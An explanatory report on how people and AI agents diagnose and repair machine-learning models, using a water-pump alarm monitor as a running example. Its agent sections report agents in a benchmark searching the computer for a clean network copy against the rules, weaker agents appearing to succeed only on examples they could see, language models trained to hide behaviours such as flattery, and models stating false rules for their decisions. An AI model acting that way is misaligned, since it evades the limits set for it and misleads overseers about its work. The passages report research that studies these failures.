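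The method did best in all four rows, but the 51.9% varied by about 16 percentage points between sessions. The students also had an easier task than a technician would, because the researchers told them that the models relied on misleading concepts and put likely ones on the list of words. The sessions therefore tested whether people could pick out a bad concept by its name or picture, not whether they would suspect one in a model that seemed to work.

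### How a correction can fail

After a correction, a model may still rely on the same cue through a different concept or input. When Enouen and Galhotra used ordinary retraining on the bird model with words, the new concepts "water" and "bamboo" replaced removed ones such as "lake" and "forest". The pump monitor could make a similar substitution without losing accuracy on its records. Suppose it also receives the room temperature, and the compressor warms every room in which it can be heard. Retraining could move the weight of 2.2 from the hum to the room temperature. The penalty would disappear, but every output would stay the same, including pump 12's false alarm.

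The obvious remedy is to look at the new explanation and mark again, as Kraus and colleagues did with the press. If there are several cues, marking only one may help little. In a test on sleep recordings, they planted one cue at a particular time and another as a steady tone, and accuracy fell to 10%. Marking only the first cue raised accuracy to 24%, while marking only the tone lowered it to 4%. Marking both raised it to 48%. A network trained without either cue reached 62%.

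Ross and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require anyone to know the cue. The software trains a model, marks every input the model relied on heavily, and trains another that has to use different inputs. It repeats this until accuracy collapses or the explanations stop changing, and an expert then chooses among the models. On the digits with grey squares, the second model already recovered normal accuracy. This could help a technician who wouldn't have suspected the hum by letting her compare a model that uses it with one that doesn't.

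A concept's name may also be wrong or incomplete. If "rough bearing" responds partly to the hum, switching off "compressor hum" leaves some of the hum's influence in place. Researchers call this leakage. A developer can test for it by mixing the hum into quiet recordings and checking whether the score for "rough bearing" rises. Showing people examples as well as names may help. Pairs of students who reviewed the same bird model agreed on 98% of the image-patch concepts, for which they saw the ten strongest examples, but on only 51% of the concepts described in words. The models had different concepts, so the examples may not explain the whole difference.

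People can mark a valid reason as wrong. If the technician had marked bearing vibration instead of the hum, retraining would have produced a monitor that relies on the hum alone. The score behind pump 12's false alarm would rise from 50% to 82%, and the score for a pump with strong bearing vibration but no hum would fall from 50% to 18%, too low to trigger an alarm. The old records wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the original model, the correctly repaired one and this damaged one each classify 82 of the 100 records correctly. To tell them apart, the developer needs cases in which the hum no longer predicts the fault, such as pumps that technicians opened after the compressor moved.

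Kulesza and colleagues guard against such mistakes with an unlimited undo button and arrows that show how each change affected the predictions. A plant could similarly keep the previous version of its model. Ross and colleagues use a penalty instead of deleting marked inputs because the marks may be imprecise. Kraus and colleagues found accuracy fell only slightly when up to 10% of the marks were wrong, but they placed the wrong marks at random. A technician who misunderstands a signal would probably mark it wrongly every time, and a test with random errors doesn't show how much damage that would do.

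Finally, the person may be correcting an unfaithful explanation. Plumb and colleagues show a heatmap that seems to show the racket detector doesn't rely on a person, yet the model no longer detected the racket once they removed the person. Ross and colleagues found a similar problem with LIME. They combined measurements of tumours and iris flowers into one dataset, and their network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when they removed the flower measurements. LIME identified only one important input, a tumour measurement, so someone relying on that explanation would have had no reason to mark the flower measurements.

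The remedy is again to test the cue directly, by adding the hum to recordings of healthy pumps and counting the alarms. This test matters even more after a correction. The penalty trains the model to produce explanations that leave out the marked input, so such an explanation is weak evidence that the repair worked.

### How often people get this control

Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024), in *From Explainable to Interactive AI*, reviewed 54 studies of people interacting with AI systems and found that only about 5% let users actively modify the model. Another 23 studies let users give feedback, and 28 allowed neither. The share is probably lower in explanation research as a whole, because the review left out studies that only showed people explanations. Its search for explainable AI research found 58 papers, none of which qualified. The reviewers attribute the shortage of studies that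 let users modify models to a lack of working systems, users' limited expertise, the risk of bias and the stakes of the task.

The metal press experiment is the closest of those described here to a plant technician's work. The EXPLAIN project, whose inspectors had suggested a similar kind of correction, helped to fund it. But the expert marked recorded curves, and the researchers tested the corrected network on other recordings, so the results don't show whether a press operator could make the same marks during a shift.

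## Are models that people can read easier to repair?

A technician's correction can go wrong if the explanation she corrects doesn't match the model. A readable model avoids this problem because a person can follow its whole calculation without a separate explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has made the best-known case for using such models in high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones.

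### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that no post-hoc explanation can match an opaque model on every input. If one did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and users can't tell which cases those are. A repairer who sees a strange result therefore has to troubleshoot both the model and the explanation.

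The second model can have faults of its own. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a mistake made while writing software to compare explanation methods. Reading the most obvious entry in LIME's output reversed every explanation. The researchers caught the mistake and wrote an automatic test for it. At the waterworks, the same mistake would lead a technician to believe that a high temperature had counted against the alarm.

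Rudin also denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. When the team interpreted the results, it found errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. It then reprocessed the data, which improved its predictions. This is close to what a repairer does, but the account comes from a participant, and no second team tried the same with an explained opaque model.

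Readable models take more work to build. To learn a short list of rules, a program can look for the list that minimises

share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, a rule has to correct at least 1% of the cases to be included. If the waterworks has 2,000 records, that is 20, so a kind of failure that has happened only five times won't get its own rule. Finding the best list is also a hard computational problem, although Rudin reports that the program CORELS solved it in under a minute for criminal records from a Florida county. The three rules it found used only age, sex and past offences. They predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US courts that needs more than 130 entries per person. If a clerk mistypes 1% of entries, about 73% of COMPAS forms will contain an error. A repairer has fewer entries to check when a model uses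 fewer inputs.

### Changing a rule, a leaf or a curve

A learned rule list for the pump monitor might look like this:

1. If the temperature is at least 85°C, raise the alarm.
2. Otherwise, if the vibration is at least 7 mm/s, raise the alarm.
3. Otherwise, if the temperature is at least 74°C and the vibration is at least 2.5 mm/s, raise the alarm.

If no rule applies, there is no alarm. Pump 12, at 75°C and 3 mm/s, sets off rule 3. Suppose the technician has confirmed the temperature, and the manufacturer says that bearings of the new design are healthy up to 79°C. The developer changes rule 3 so that it starts at 80°C for pumps of that design. The edit silences the alarm for those pumps from 74°C up to 80°C with vibration from 2.5 up to 7 mm/s, and it can't change any other output. She knows this without running any records, whereas with the forest she had to run all the old records to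 find out which cases an edit might affect. She still needs evidence that bearings in that range are healthy.

The order of the rules matters. If she deleted rule 1, most hot pumps would still trigger rule 2 or 3, and only those vibrating at less than 2.5 mm/s would lose their alarm. Working this out takes a moment even with three rules.

In a decision tree, every reading ends at one leaf, so changing the value of a leaf affects only the readings that reach it. An additive model works differently. It gives each input a curve, reads one number off each curve, and adds them up:

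s = β₀ + f₁(v) + f₂(T)

Here v is vibration, T is temperature and β₀ is a constant. The three-parameter pump score has this form, but its curves are straight lines. Suppose β₀ is −1 and pump 12 gets 0.2 from the vibration curve and 0.8 from the temperature curve. Its score is 0, so the probability is 50% and the alarm sounds. If the developer lowers the temperature curve by 0.5 between 74°C and 76°C, pump 12's probability drops to 38%. A pump at 75°C and 8 mm/s, where the vibration curve gives 2, drops from 86% to 79%, and its alarm still sounds. Every pump in that temperature range loses 0.5 from its score, whatever its vibration.

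| Model | What a repairer can change | Readings affected |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | The value of a leaf | Those that reach the leaf |
| Decision tree | The threshold in a comparison | Those that reach the comparison and lie between the old and new thresholds |
| Rule list | The condition of a rule | Those that no earlier rule catches and that meet only the old or only the new condition |
| Additive model | Part of one input's curve | All those in that part, by the same change in score |

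A readable model therefore makes it much easier to choose a change and predict its effect. It helps less with finding the cause, since rule 3 would set off the same alarm if the sensor read 5°C too high.

### What physicians changed in two hospital models

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a program for editing the curves of an additive model with a mouse. Users can flatten part of a curve, draw a straight line across it or make it rise steadily. The program immediately shows how each edit changes accuracy, both overall and for the affected cases, and keeps a history so that users can undo any edit.

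A physician on the team used it on a model that predicts which children should be treated for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model was trained on data from 26,564 patients. Its temperature curve peaked at 96°F, so a child at 96°F appeared to be at higher risk than one at 95°F. The physician removed the peak because there is no physiological reason for it. The curve also dipped between 103°F and 104°F, perhaps because doctors had waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down and had started treatment too late for it to be counted in the model. The physician flattened the dip, worried that it might lead doctors to think children in that range were healthier than they were.

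The team also edited a model that predicts whether a patient will die of pneumonia. According to the model, asthma lowered the risk, probably because patients with asthma had received care sooner. A hospital that used the model for admissions might have denied them that care, so the team removed the effect of asthma. The predicted risk also fell sharply after age 100, and the team raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000, this edit affected 28 patients and turned two correct predictions into false alarms, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. The program also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women.

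A small loss of accuracy on old records isn't a good reason to reject such an edit, because the records contain the same distortion as the model. A pump monitor could develop a similar fault if technicians always serviced a pump within hours of its bearings reaching 85°C. Few of those pumps would fail, so the curve would drop above 85°C and the monitor would treat the hottest bearings as safe. A technician looking at the curve would have a good chance of spotting the drop, and would know its cause.

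People who see the same curve may still edit it differently. Seven data scientists tried GAM Changer on a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. All seven gave it the top rating for enjoyment, but they disagreed about a part of the model that gave lower scores to applicants with very little debt. Five thought the pattern made sense, since these applicants may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they thought a model shouldn't penalize people for having no debt. Another participant thought it was more objective to retrain a model until it learned the expected pattern. Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the edited hospital models led to better care.

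Correlated inputs can also make an edit less effective. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026) describes models of vibration at a dairy plant. The plant's records counted as abnormal only when the overall vibration passed a threshold, but the training procedure assigned part of the effect to vibration along one axis, which rises and falls almost exactly with the overall level. If a developer flattened the curve for overall vibration, some of that effect would remain in the curve for the single axis.

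### Decision trees for worn turbine parts

In *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process*, Zhu, Ebel and colleagues present a system that advises engineers on used gas-turbine parts, such as blades. Engineers normally look up each kind of damage in a repair manual. If the manual doesn't cover it, experts decide whether to use the part as it is, rework it or scrap it, and their decisions are added to the manual only every one or two years. The system learns from these decisions and suggests one of the three options. Practitioners had asked for reasons they could understand and for models that could adapt to new kinds of defect. The researchers chose decision trees to meet both requests, and the system uses engineers' corrections in its next round of training.

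On data from a gas-turbine company, the trees reached an F1 score of 88.5%. To avoid being too lenient, the system suggests the most serious option with an estimated probability above 30%. For example, if it estimates a 40% chance that a part is usable, 22% that it needs rework and 38% that it is scrap, it suggests scrap. This rule cut the share of suggestions that were too lenient from 8.0% to 5.0% and lowered the F1 score by only 0.5%. But the rule doesn't depend on the model being readable, since an engineer could also apply it to the output of a neural network.

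Zhu and colleagues think that using decision trees meets the demand for understandable results. They didn't test whether engineers could follow the trees or correct them faster than another kind of model, and they didn't compare the trees' accuracy with that of an opaque model. They also don't report whether the trees are small enough to read.

### How much accuracy does a readable model give up?

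For tables of sensor values, using a readable model often loses little accuracy. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, states that most algorithms are about equally accurate on tabular data. The choice of readable model also matters. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real datasets. When the task was to predict a number, such as how many weeks a bearing has left, additive models built with boosted trees and programs that search for a formula gave the best results. Methods that aim for very compact models took much longer to train.

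*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* found that an opaque model predicted modestly better than a readable additive one. Given one case with the outcome and one without, the opaque model scored the first higher 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for the additive model. The researchers conclude that their results lean against Rudin, because the explanations of the opaque model lost little of what the readable model would have shown. However, they judged explanations by how well the explanations predicted outcomes, and an explanation could do well on that test without showing a developer what to change.

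Opaque models for tables have also improved since Rudin wrote. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on 51 datasets. The top method, Kumo-Tabular, had a win rate of 95% against the other methods, while a carefully tuned set of boosted trees had 56%. Win rates don't show how much better the winner was, so a readable model might rank low and still be accurate enough for a plant. But we can no longer safely assume that all methods will perform about equally.

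A tie between a readable model and an opaque one can also be misleading. At the dairy plant, an additive model and an opaque one both classified the test records correctly. But the labels were defined by a threshold, so a single comparison with that threshold would have classified the records correctly too. The result therefore doesn't show that a readable model can detect a failing bearing.

Images and raw signals are harder because the individual inputs mean nothing to a person. Engineers can calculate the vibration strength at each bearing frequency and give those figures to a readable model, but the model then can't use anything the calculation leaves out. Some of the networks Decker and colleagues studied relied on signals outside the frequencies engineers check. A concept bottleneck model is a compromise, because a person can read how it combines its concepts but not how it recognises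 them.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* argues that interpretable models could perform well on even the hardest image benchmarks. But Rudin lets the definition of "interpretable" vary by field and includes models that compare new cases with similar ones. Such a model may be easier to examine than an ordinary network, though someone repairing it can't necessarily follow its whole calculation.

### Overlooking mistakes in a visible model

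Rudin mentions a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which indicated the type of machine, and asserts that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem. That seems too confident, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) found in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that people can overlook a large mistake even when they can see the whole model.

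In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that had either two inputs or eight. Some people saw the weight on each input, and others saw only the predictions. People who saw the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions, while those who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even people who saw no weights. Eight inputs is not many for a plant, and linear models are among the simplest models.

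The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights, including the one for bathrooms, corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The result was the same in a second experiment, which used prices closer to the US average. In the third, everyone made their own estimates before seeing the model, and people who saw the weights did better. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. The researchers suspect that the extra detail had distracted people from the apartment.

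The physicians may have found faults because they were experts looking for them in a whole model, whereas the participants were members of the public judging one apartment at a time. A technician responding to an alarm is in between, because she knows pumps but has only one case to judge. The experiments suggest that she should record her own opinion of the pump before she sees the rule, and that the software should warn her when a reading is unlike anything in the training records.

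### Thousands of readable rules

A model can become hard to repair even when people can read every part of it. In the 1980s the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used a program called XCON to check customers' orders and work out where each component should go in the cabinet. XCON ran on if-then rules that people had written. Polit describes its early years from inside the company in *R1 And Beyond*. Carnegie Mellon University delivered XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules. DEC's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from the university before they could maintain it themselves, and by then it had about 1,000 rules. DEC later set up a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship to train people for such work. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of a system like this.

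*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 rules a week. XCON still worked well enough, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC was writing a successor in a new language designed to make maintenance easier.

A person can see what a rule does without knowing why somebody wrote it or which other rules depend on it. In *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*, Yen, Juang and MacGregor blame this for much of the difficulty with large rule-based systems, where the purpose of each rule is usually not well specified. It took only a moment to work out what would happen without rule 1 of the pump monitor, but nobody could do the same for a system of 6,200 rules by reading them.

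Manual edits to a learned model can pile up as XCON's rules did. If the waterworks adds an exception for every new pump and every odd alarm, its three rules could become 300. A developer can retrain a learned model on new records, whereas people had to rewrite XCON's rules whenever DEC's products changed. But retraining would remove all the manual edits, including the good ones. A pneumonia model retrained on the same hospital records, for example, would learn again that asthma is protective. The developer therefore needs to write down the reason for each edit and reapply the edits whose reasons still hold.

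### Combining written rules with learned models

*Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (Hamilton and Ali, 2025) reviews five years of research on predicting equipment failures. Learned models were generally more accurate than rules written by experts, but they needed a lot of labelled data and performed poorly in new environments. The rules were easy to follow but produced many false alarms and needed constant manual adjustment. Hamilton and Ali recommend systems that combine learned models with written rules.

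One way to do this is to test a learned model against written knowledge. Engineers at the waterworks might require that, at the same vibration, a hotter bearing never get a lower probability of failure. A program can check this by raising the temperature in many readings and checking whether the output falls. The two-unit pump network from earlier would fail the test, because at 1 mm/s its score can fall as the temperature rises. The developer would discover the fault without reading the network or suspecting anything beforehand. She could also build the requirement into training, so that the next model can't break it.

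Hybrids can be harder to repair if both parts contribute to every output. Hamilton and Ali list two drawbacks of hybrids: merging different models' outputs is difficult, and the work requires expertise in several kinds of modelling. If the pump monitor averaged a rule list and a neural network, a false alarm could come from either, and the repairer would again have two models to troubleshoot. The turbine system avoids this by using the repair manual's rules for the defects the manual covers and decision trees for the rest. An engineer who gets a bad suggestion therefore knows whether to correct a rule in the manual or a past decision in the training data.

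## Can an AI assistant explain or repair the model for the technician?

A waterworks that doesn't want to replace its opaque pump monitor with a readable one could give the technician an AI assistant. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can turn a chart of attributions into a few sentences about the pump. An AI agent, a language model that can also run programs and act on the results, can look for the fault and change the monitor. A bad change can do more harm than a badly worded explanation of one alarm, because it can affect all forty pumps.

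### Putting an explanation into the technician's words

Bayer, Lohr and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs*, built an assistant for a robot arm that places screws into holes at different angles. Several models predict whether a placement will succeed. The researchers stored facts about the tasks, datasets and models in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, along with explanations of the models' results. The assistant answers a question in four steps:

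1. The language model sees the categories in the graph and picks the relevant ones, such as datasets.
2. It picks the entries to start from, such as the dataset from September 2024.
3. A program gives it the facts linked to those entries. The language model can ask for more, and the search ends when it has enough or the program finds nothing new.
4. The language model writes an answer based on those facts.

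In one example, the assistant correctly named the only task that depended on the September dataset. A developer who found wrong labels in some pump records could ask it a similar question to find every model trained on those records.

Twenty people who work with AI professionally rated eight answers for developers and eight for workers, on a scale from 1 to 5. The developer answers got slightly higher and more uniform ratings. The worker answers got lower ratings for length as the questions became more complex. The raters wanted a short summary first, with details for those who needed them. Unexplained technical terms in the worker answers sometimes confused the raters.

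This comparison provides little evidence about shop-floor workers, because none took part and the same 20 people rated both sets. The researchers had also checked the facts in the answers beforehand, so the ratings cover only presentation, and a highly rated assistant could still often be wrong in use.

A separate test with 24 awkward questions did look for mistakes. The assistant reliably declined clearly off-topic questions and corrected most false premises. But it tended to guess what an ambiguous question meant, and it often offered guidance for actions it couldn't perform. When the researchers asked which of two tasks was easier, it chose picking up screws, partly because the graph linked no models to that task. The missing link may only mean that nobody had built a model for it. An assistant at the waterworks could make the same mistake by calling a pump reliable because its maintenance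 record is empty.

### Catching a fluent but false explanation

An explanation can read well and still be false. The language model may misreport the attribution, or the attribution may misrepresent the monitor.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested how much false explanations matter. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, according to a hidden rule. Some models also learned to state their real rule, and others to state a false rule based on entirely different facts. An AI agent then saw ten of a model's decisions and predicted the rest. Honest explanations raised its accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. False ones lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%, a drop within the margin of error. The agent could check each stated rule against the ten decisions, which may have made the false rules less misleading, but a technician looking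 at a single alarm can't do that.

She can, however, test the assistant's explanation by changing an input and running the monitor again. Suppose the assistant writes that vibration caused pump 12's alarm and temperature had no effect. In the two-unit network, entering 70°C instead of 75°C lowers the score from 0 to −1 and clears the alarm, so the statement is false. The test works whether the mistake came from the language model or from the attribution, because it uses neither. But the change has to be large enough. At 74°C the score would still be 0, and the false statement would seem true.

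Running the monitor again can't confirm a statement about the plant. If the assistant writes that somebody replaced the bearing in March, the technician needs to see the work order, so the software should link each such statement to its source. It should also show the original attribution next to the text. The technician still has to measure the bearing's temperature, because even an accurate explanation doesn't show whether the sensor is right.

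### How a diagnosing agent works

Seydou and Sharma (2026), in *DeepFix*, present a tool that looks for faults in a model and its training data. For the pump monitor, it would work like this:

1. A program on the developer's computer runs standard checks. DeepFix has 80, of which 44 are for tables like the pump records. They look for problems such as missing values, identical records with different labels, and groups of cases on which the model does badly.
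2. The program sends a summary of the results to a server and keeps the raw records on the developer's computer.
3. Three AI agents work in parallel. One examines the statistics of the data, another the failed checks, and the third the saved model.
4. A fourth agent combines their findings, proposes root causes and searches the web for established advice.
5. It ranks the causes by severity and by how confident it is, and recommends what to do about each.

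Despite its name, DeepFix leaves the repair to the developer.

Some of pump 12's possible faults would be easier to find this way than others. If technicians replaced some sound bearings as a precaution, the records may contain pumps with the same readings but different labels, and one of the checks looks for such mismatches. A bad sensor on one pump would be harder to spot. If each of the forty pumps supplies the same number of readings, a sensor that reads 5°C too high raises the overall average by only 0.125°C.

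The evidence for DeepFix so far consists of interviews, demonstrations and one consulting project, which estimated food waste from photographs. DeepFix reported that 75% of the labels in the test set didn't occur in the training set, and that the two sets differed in brightness and colour. It recommended splitting the data again and standardising how people take the photographs. Seydou and Sharma report that this diagnosis was correct and saved somebody from looking through hundreds of images. But the figures came from the standard checks, and a developer might have reached the same conclusion from them without an agent. The researchers plan to compare DeepFix with fixed rules and to run a study with 30 users. Until they do, we don't know how often its top-ranked cause is correct.

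### Agents that change the model

Agents can now repair some networks by editing their parameters directly. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on 42 networks for tasks such as classifying images or processing language. In each network, another agent had hidden two or three bugs by moving, reordering or changing the sign of up to 3% of the parameters. The agent under test had 25 minutes and could run the network 50 times, but it couldn't retrain it. It wasn't told that the network was damaged, only that another network of the same design scored higher.

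The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average. The second best recovered 49%, and most recovered between 10% and 38%. Extra time helped a lot. With two hours, Google's Gemini 4 Neon went from 25% to 83% on nine of the problems.

Most models were better at finding the bugs than at repairing them. Thirteen of the 19 found bugs in at least two thirds of their attempts, but agents often corrected one bug, saw no improvement and undid the correction. The researchers had chosen bugs that hide one another, so that correcting only one would recover less than 20% of the loss.

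The same thing can happen with a pump. Suppose pump 12's temperature sensor reads 5°C high and its vibration sensor reads 1 mm/s high. The three-parameter model receives 75°C and 4 mm/s, which gives a score of 1 and an alarm.

| Correction | Score | Probability | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73% | Yes |
| Temperature only | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| Vibration only | 0 | 50% | Yes |
| Both | −1 | 27% | No |

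A repairer who compares the probability before and after an edit would see that a correct first step had helped and continue, while one who watches only the alarm might undo it. OpenAI's models, which took the top four places in the benchmark, were the most likely to propose comparing a network before and after an edit on the same examples. Testing wasn't enough by itself, since one of OpenAI's weaker models tested its ideas about as often and recovered only 10%.

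Bugs like these are a favourable case for an agent, because the original parameters were right and the agent only has to put them back. If the pump monitor learned from wrong labels, it never had the right parameters. The agent would have to find out which bearings were sound, and that information isn't in the network. A plant might have an easier option that the benchmark ruled out, which is to restore a clean copy of the network. Six of the models searched the computer for one, and the researchers treated this as an attempt to get around the rules. At the waterworks, going back to the last version that worked could be the best first step.

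### How much work agents can do alone

Agents increasingly finish work such as retraining a small model on corrected records by themselves. According to OpenAI's estimates, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The share also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

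Agents do much worse when they have to gather information from several people. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of 11 leading models in a simulated software company. For each assignment, 26 simulated colleagues held different parts of the requirements, some of which conflicted. The two best models passed about 63% of the tests that checked whether a change fixed the problem, but completed fewer than 8% of their assignments. The waterworks has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The technician knows which bearings were sound, the process engineer knows when the compressor moved, and the vendor may have the training code.

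An agent may also settle on one line of investigation too early. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 120 real bugs from systems that run across many computers and found that this tunnel vision was a recurring weakness. An agent that saw the high temperature at pump 12 might likewise keep adjusting the model and never ask anyone to check the sensor.

### Do explanation tools help an agent?

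Giving an agent diagnostic tools doesn't necessarily make it better at diagnosis. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 67 tools that inspect data, check code and examine experiments, then asked agents to improve machine-learning models. With the tools, Gemini 3.6 Flash's success rate fell from 65% to 61%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell from 65% to 62%. Training a smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to use the tools raised its success rate from 36% to 69%. When the researchers hid the tools' results from a trained model, its success rate dropped by 15 percentage points, so it had been using those results.

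*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap when agents investigated language models that had learned to hide a behaviour, such as flattering every user. Tools that revealed relevant evidence when tested alone often failed to improve the agent's success. Some agents barely used the tool, and others followed false leads. Some had the right evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis, much like the people in earlier experiments who saw a revealing heatmap and still missed the fault. The most effective tools prompted the model in many different ways without using its internal signals. Tools that did use those signals helped in some cases and did harm in others.

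In *Pando*, too, most tools for inspecting a model's internals did no better than studying its ten sample decisions. Gradient-based attributions were the exception, raising accuracy by about three to five percentage points. Zhong and colleagues found that these attributions reflected which facts the decision depended on, while the other tools mostly picked up which facts were present. Where a model's own explanations were truthful, prompting for them worked at least as well as any of the tools.

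These experiments asked agents to improve, investigate or predict a model. Rachum and colleagues want to measure directly whether explanations help an agent repair one. In EvalXRL, their planned benchmark of broken controllers, the agent can use an explanation method repeatedly, for example to test a new suspicion, before it submits a repair. The score is

repair score = (repaired − broken) / (working − broken)

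where each term is the controller's performance in that state, and the result is kept between 0 and 1. Suppose a controller that cools a data centre earns 100 points when it works and 40 when its temperature sensor reads high. If an agent without explanations brings it back to 70 points, the repair score is 0.5. If an agent with explanations reaches 85, the score is 0.75, so the explanation method gets credit for 0.25.

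A third agent would receive a plain description of the fault. If it scored 0.9, the missing 0.1 would probably reflect the difficulty of making the repair once the cause is known. The researchers also predict that at least one explanation method will leave an agent worse off than no explanation, by pointing to something true that isn't the cause. For example, "high temperature" at pump 12 would mislead the agent if the sensor were wrong.

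EvalXRL is still only a design. Even a good score wouldn't show that an explanation helps a technician, because a language model processes long tables of numbers differently from how a person reads a chart. The researchers propose checking this in interviews with about 12 people who know software engineering, but that would leave out technicians.

### Who leads when a novice uses an assistant?

An assistant can also advise a person who makes the repair. Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, watched eight university students with limited machine-learning experience debug a program with help from ChatGPT. The program trained a random forest to predict whether a person has a high income. The researchers had put three problems in the program: the trees could grow complicated enough to memorise the training data, the data was split without being shuffled, and it included too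 few people with high incomes.

Every student tackled at least one problem, and two solved all three. The original model had an F1 score of 0.16 on new data, and the researchers could raise it to about 0.32 at best. The students' versions scored between 0 and 0.28, so at least one student made the model worse.

Some students led, forming their own ideas about the cause and asking specific questions. Others asked things like "What is wrong with this code?" and followed the assistant's suggestions. Four of the five highest scorers led in at least half of their exchanges. Those who followed were more likely to accept bad advice, while those who led were more likely to reject good advice. Scores correlated strongly with how well the students had done on a short quiz about machine learning (0.93), but not with how experienced they said they were.

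Leading ChatGPT didn't help if the student's idea was wrong. One student asked for code to put all the inputs on the same scale, which a random forest doesn't need, and ChatGPT supplied it without objecting. Open questions sometimes produced more than ten suggestions, too many for the student to sort through in time. Afterwards, all eight students believed they had learned something, but they were no more confident about debugging.

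With eight participants and no group that worked without ChatGPT, the study can't show how much ChatGPT helped. It also used 4o-mini, which was much weaker than current models. A current model might have found all three problems at once, but someone would still have to notice a wrong assumption. If a technician tells the assistant that the bearing is definitely at 75°C because the screen shows that temperature, the assistant may suggest a repair for the wrong fault.

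### Does the technician gain control or a second black box?

An agent could let technicians make repairs that they now have to leave to others. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the company's non-technical staff regularly use its coding agent for technical work, including debugging. At the waterworks, a technician could tell an agent which bearings she had found to be sound, and the agent could correct the labels, retrain the monitor and show her which alarms had changed. She might finish the repair in an afternoon instead of waiting for the developer's next visit. She would still need the training records and permission to use them, which an outside vendor might refuse.

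But the agent is far larger and harder to read than the pump monitor. If it diagnoses the fault, changes the model and reports that the change worked, the technician depends on it as completely as she used to depend on the developer. She may also become dependent on the company that supplies the language model. DeepFix normally sends its summaries to such a company, although a plant can avoid this by running a language model on its own computers.

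How much this matters depends on whether she can check the result without the agent. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report in which much of the work shifted from writing code to verifying its output. Technicians can verify a repaired pump monitor more easily than they can write one, because they know what they found when they opened the pumps. The plant could hide some of those cases from the agent and test the repaired monitor on them. Hiding them matters because, in tests by Faro and colleagues, three of the weaker models often seemed to recover at least 75% of a network's performance on the examples they could see, but almost never did so on hidden ones.

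If a fault shows up in past cases, the technician can test the repair on them without understanding the agent, just as she can test a rewound motor without knowing how the workshop rewound it. For a rare fault, the plant may have no past case to test. She would then be relying on the agent's account of its own work, so a developer should examine the change before anyone approves it.

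## What else does a repairer need, and who may make the change?

Whoever changes the pump monitor, whether a developer, a vendor or an AI agent, has to find out whether the new version works better than the old one, and an explanation can't show that. The repairer needs records from before the change, tests to run after it and a way to undo it. The repairer may also need permission, because the law treats some repairs as making a new product.

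### What to keep before anything breaks

Most of what a repairer needs is impossible to recreate after a fault appears, so the plant has to save it in advance.

| What the plant keeps | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Training records, with who gave each label and how | Correcting wrong labels and retraining |
| Every version of the model, with its settings and software | Finding the change that introduced a fault, and going back |
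| Confirmed cases from the plant that no version has trained on | Counting errors before and after a repair |
| Live readings and the model's outputs | Replaying an alarm |
| Dates of work on pumps, sensors and nearby equipment | Matching a change in the alarms to a change in the plant |

Suppose the vendor installed a new version of the monitor on 1 March, a crew moved the compressor on 2 March, and false alarms began on 3 March. The developer can run the old version on the March readings. If it raises the same false alarms, the new version didn't cause them, and she should look at the compressor. She needs both the old version and the readings to run this test.

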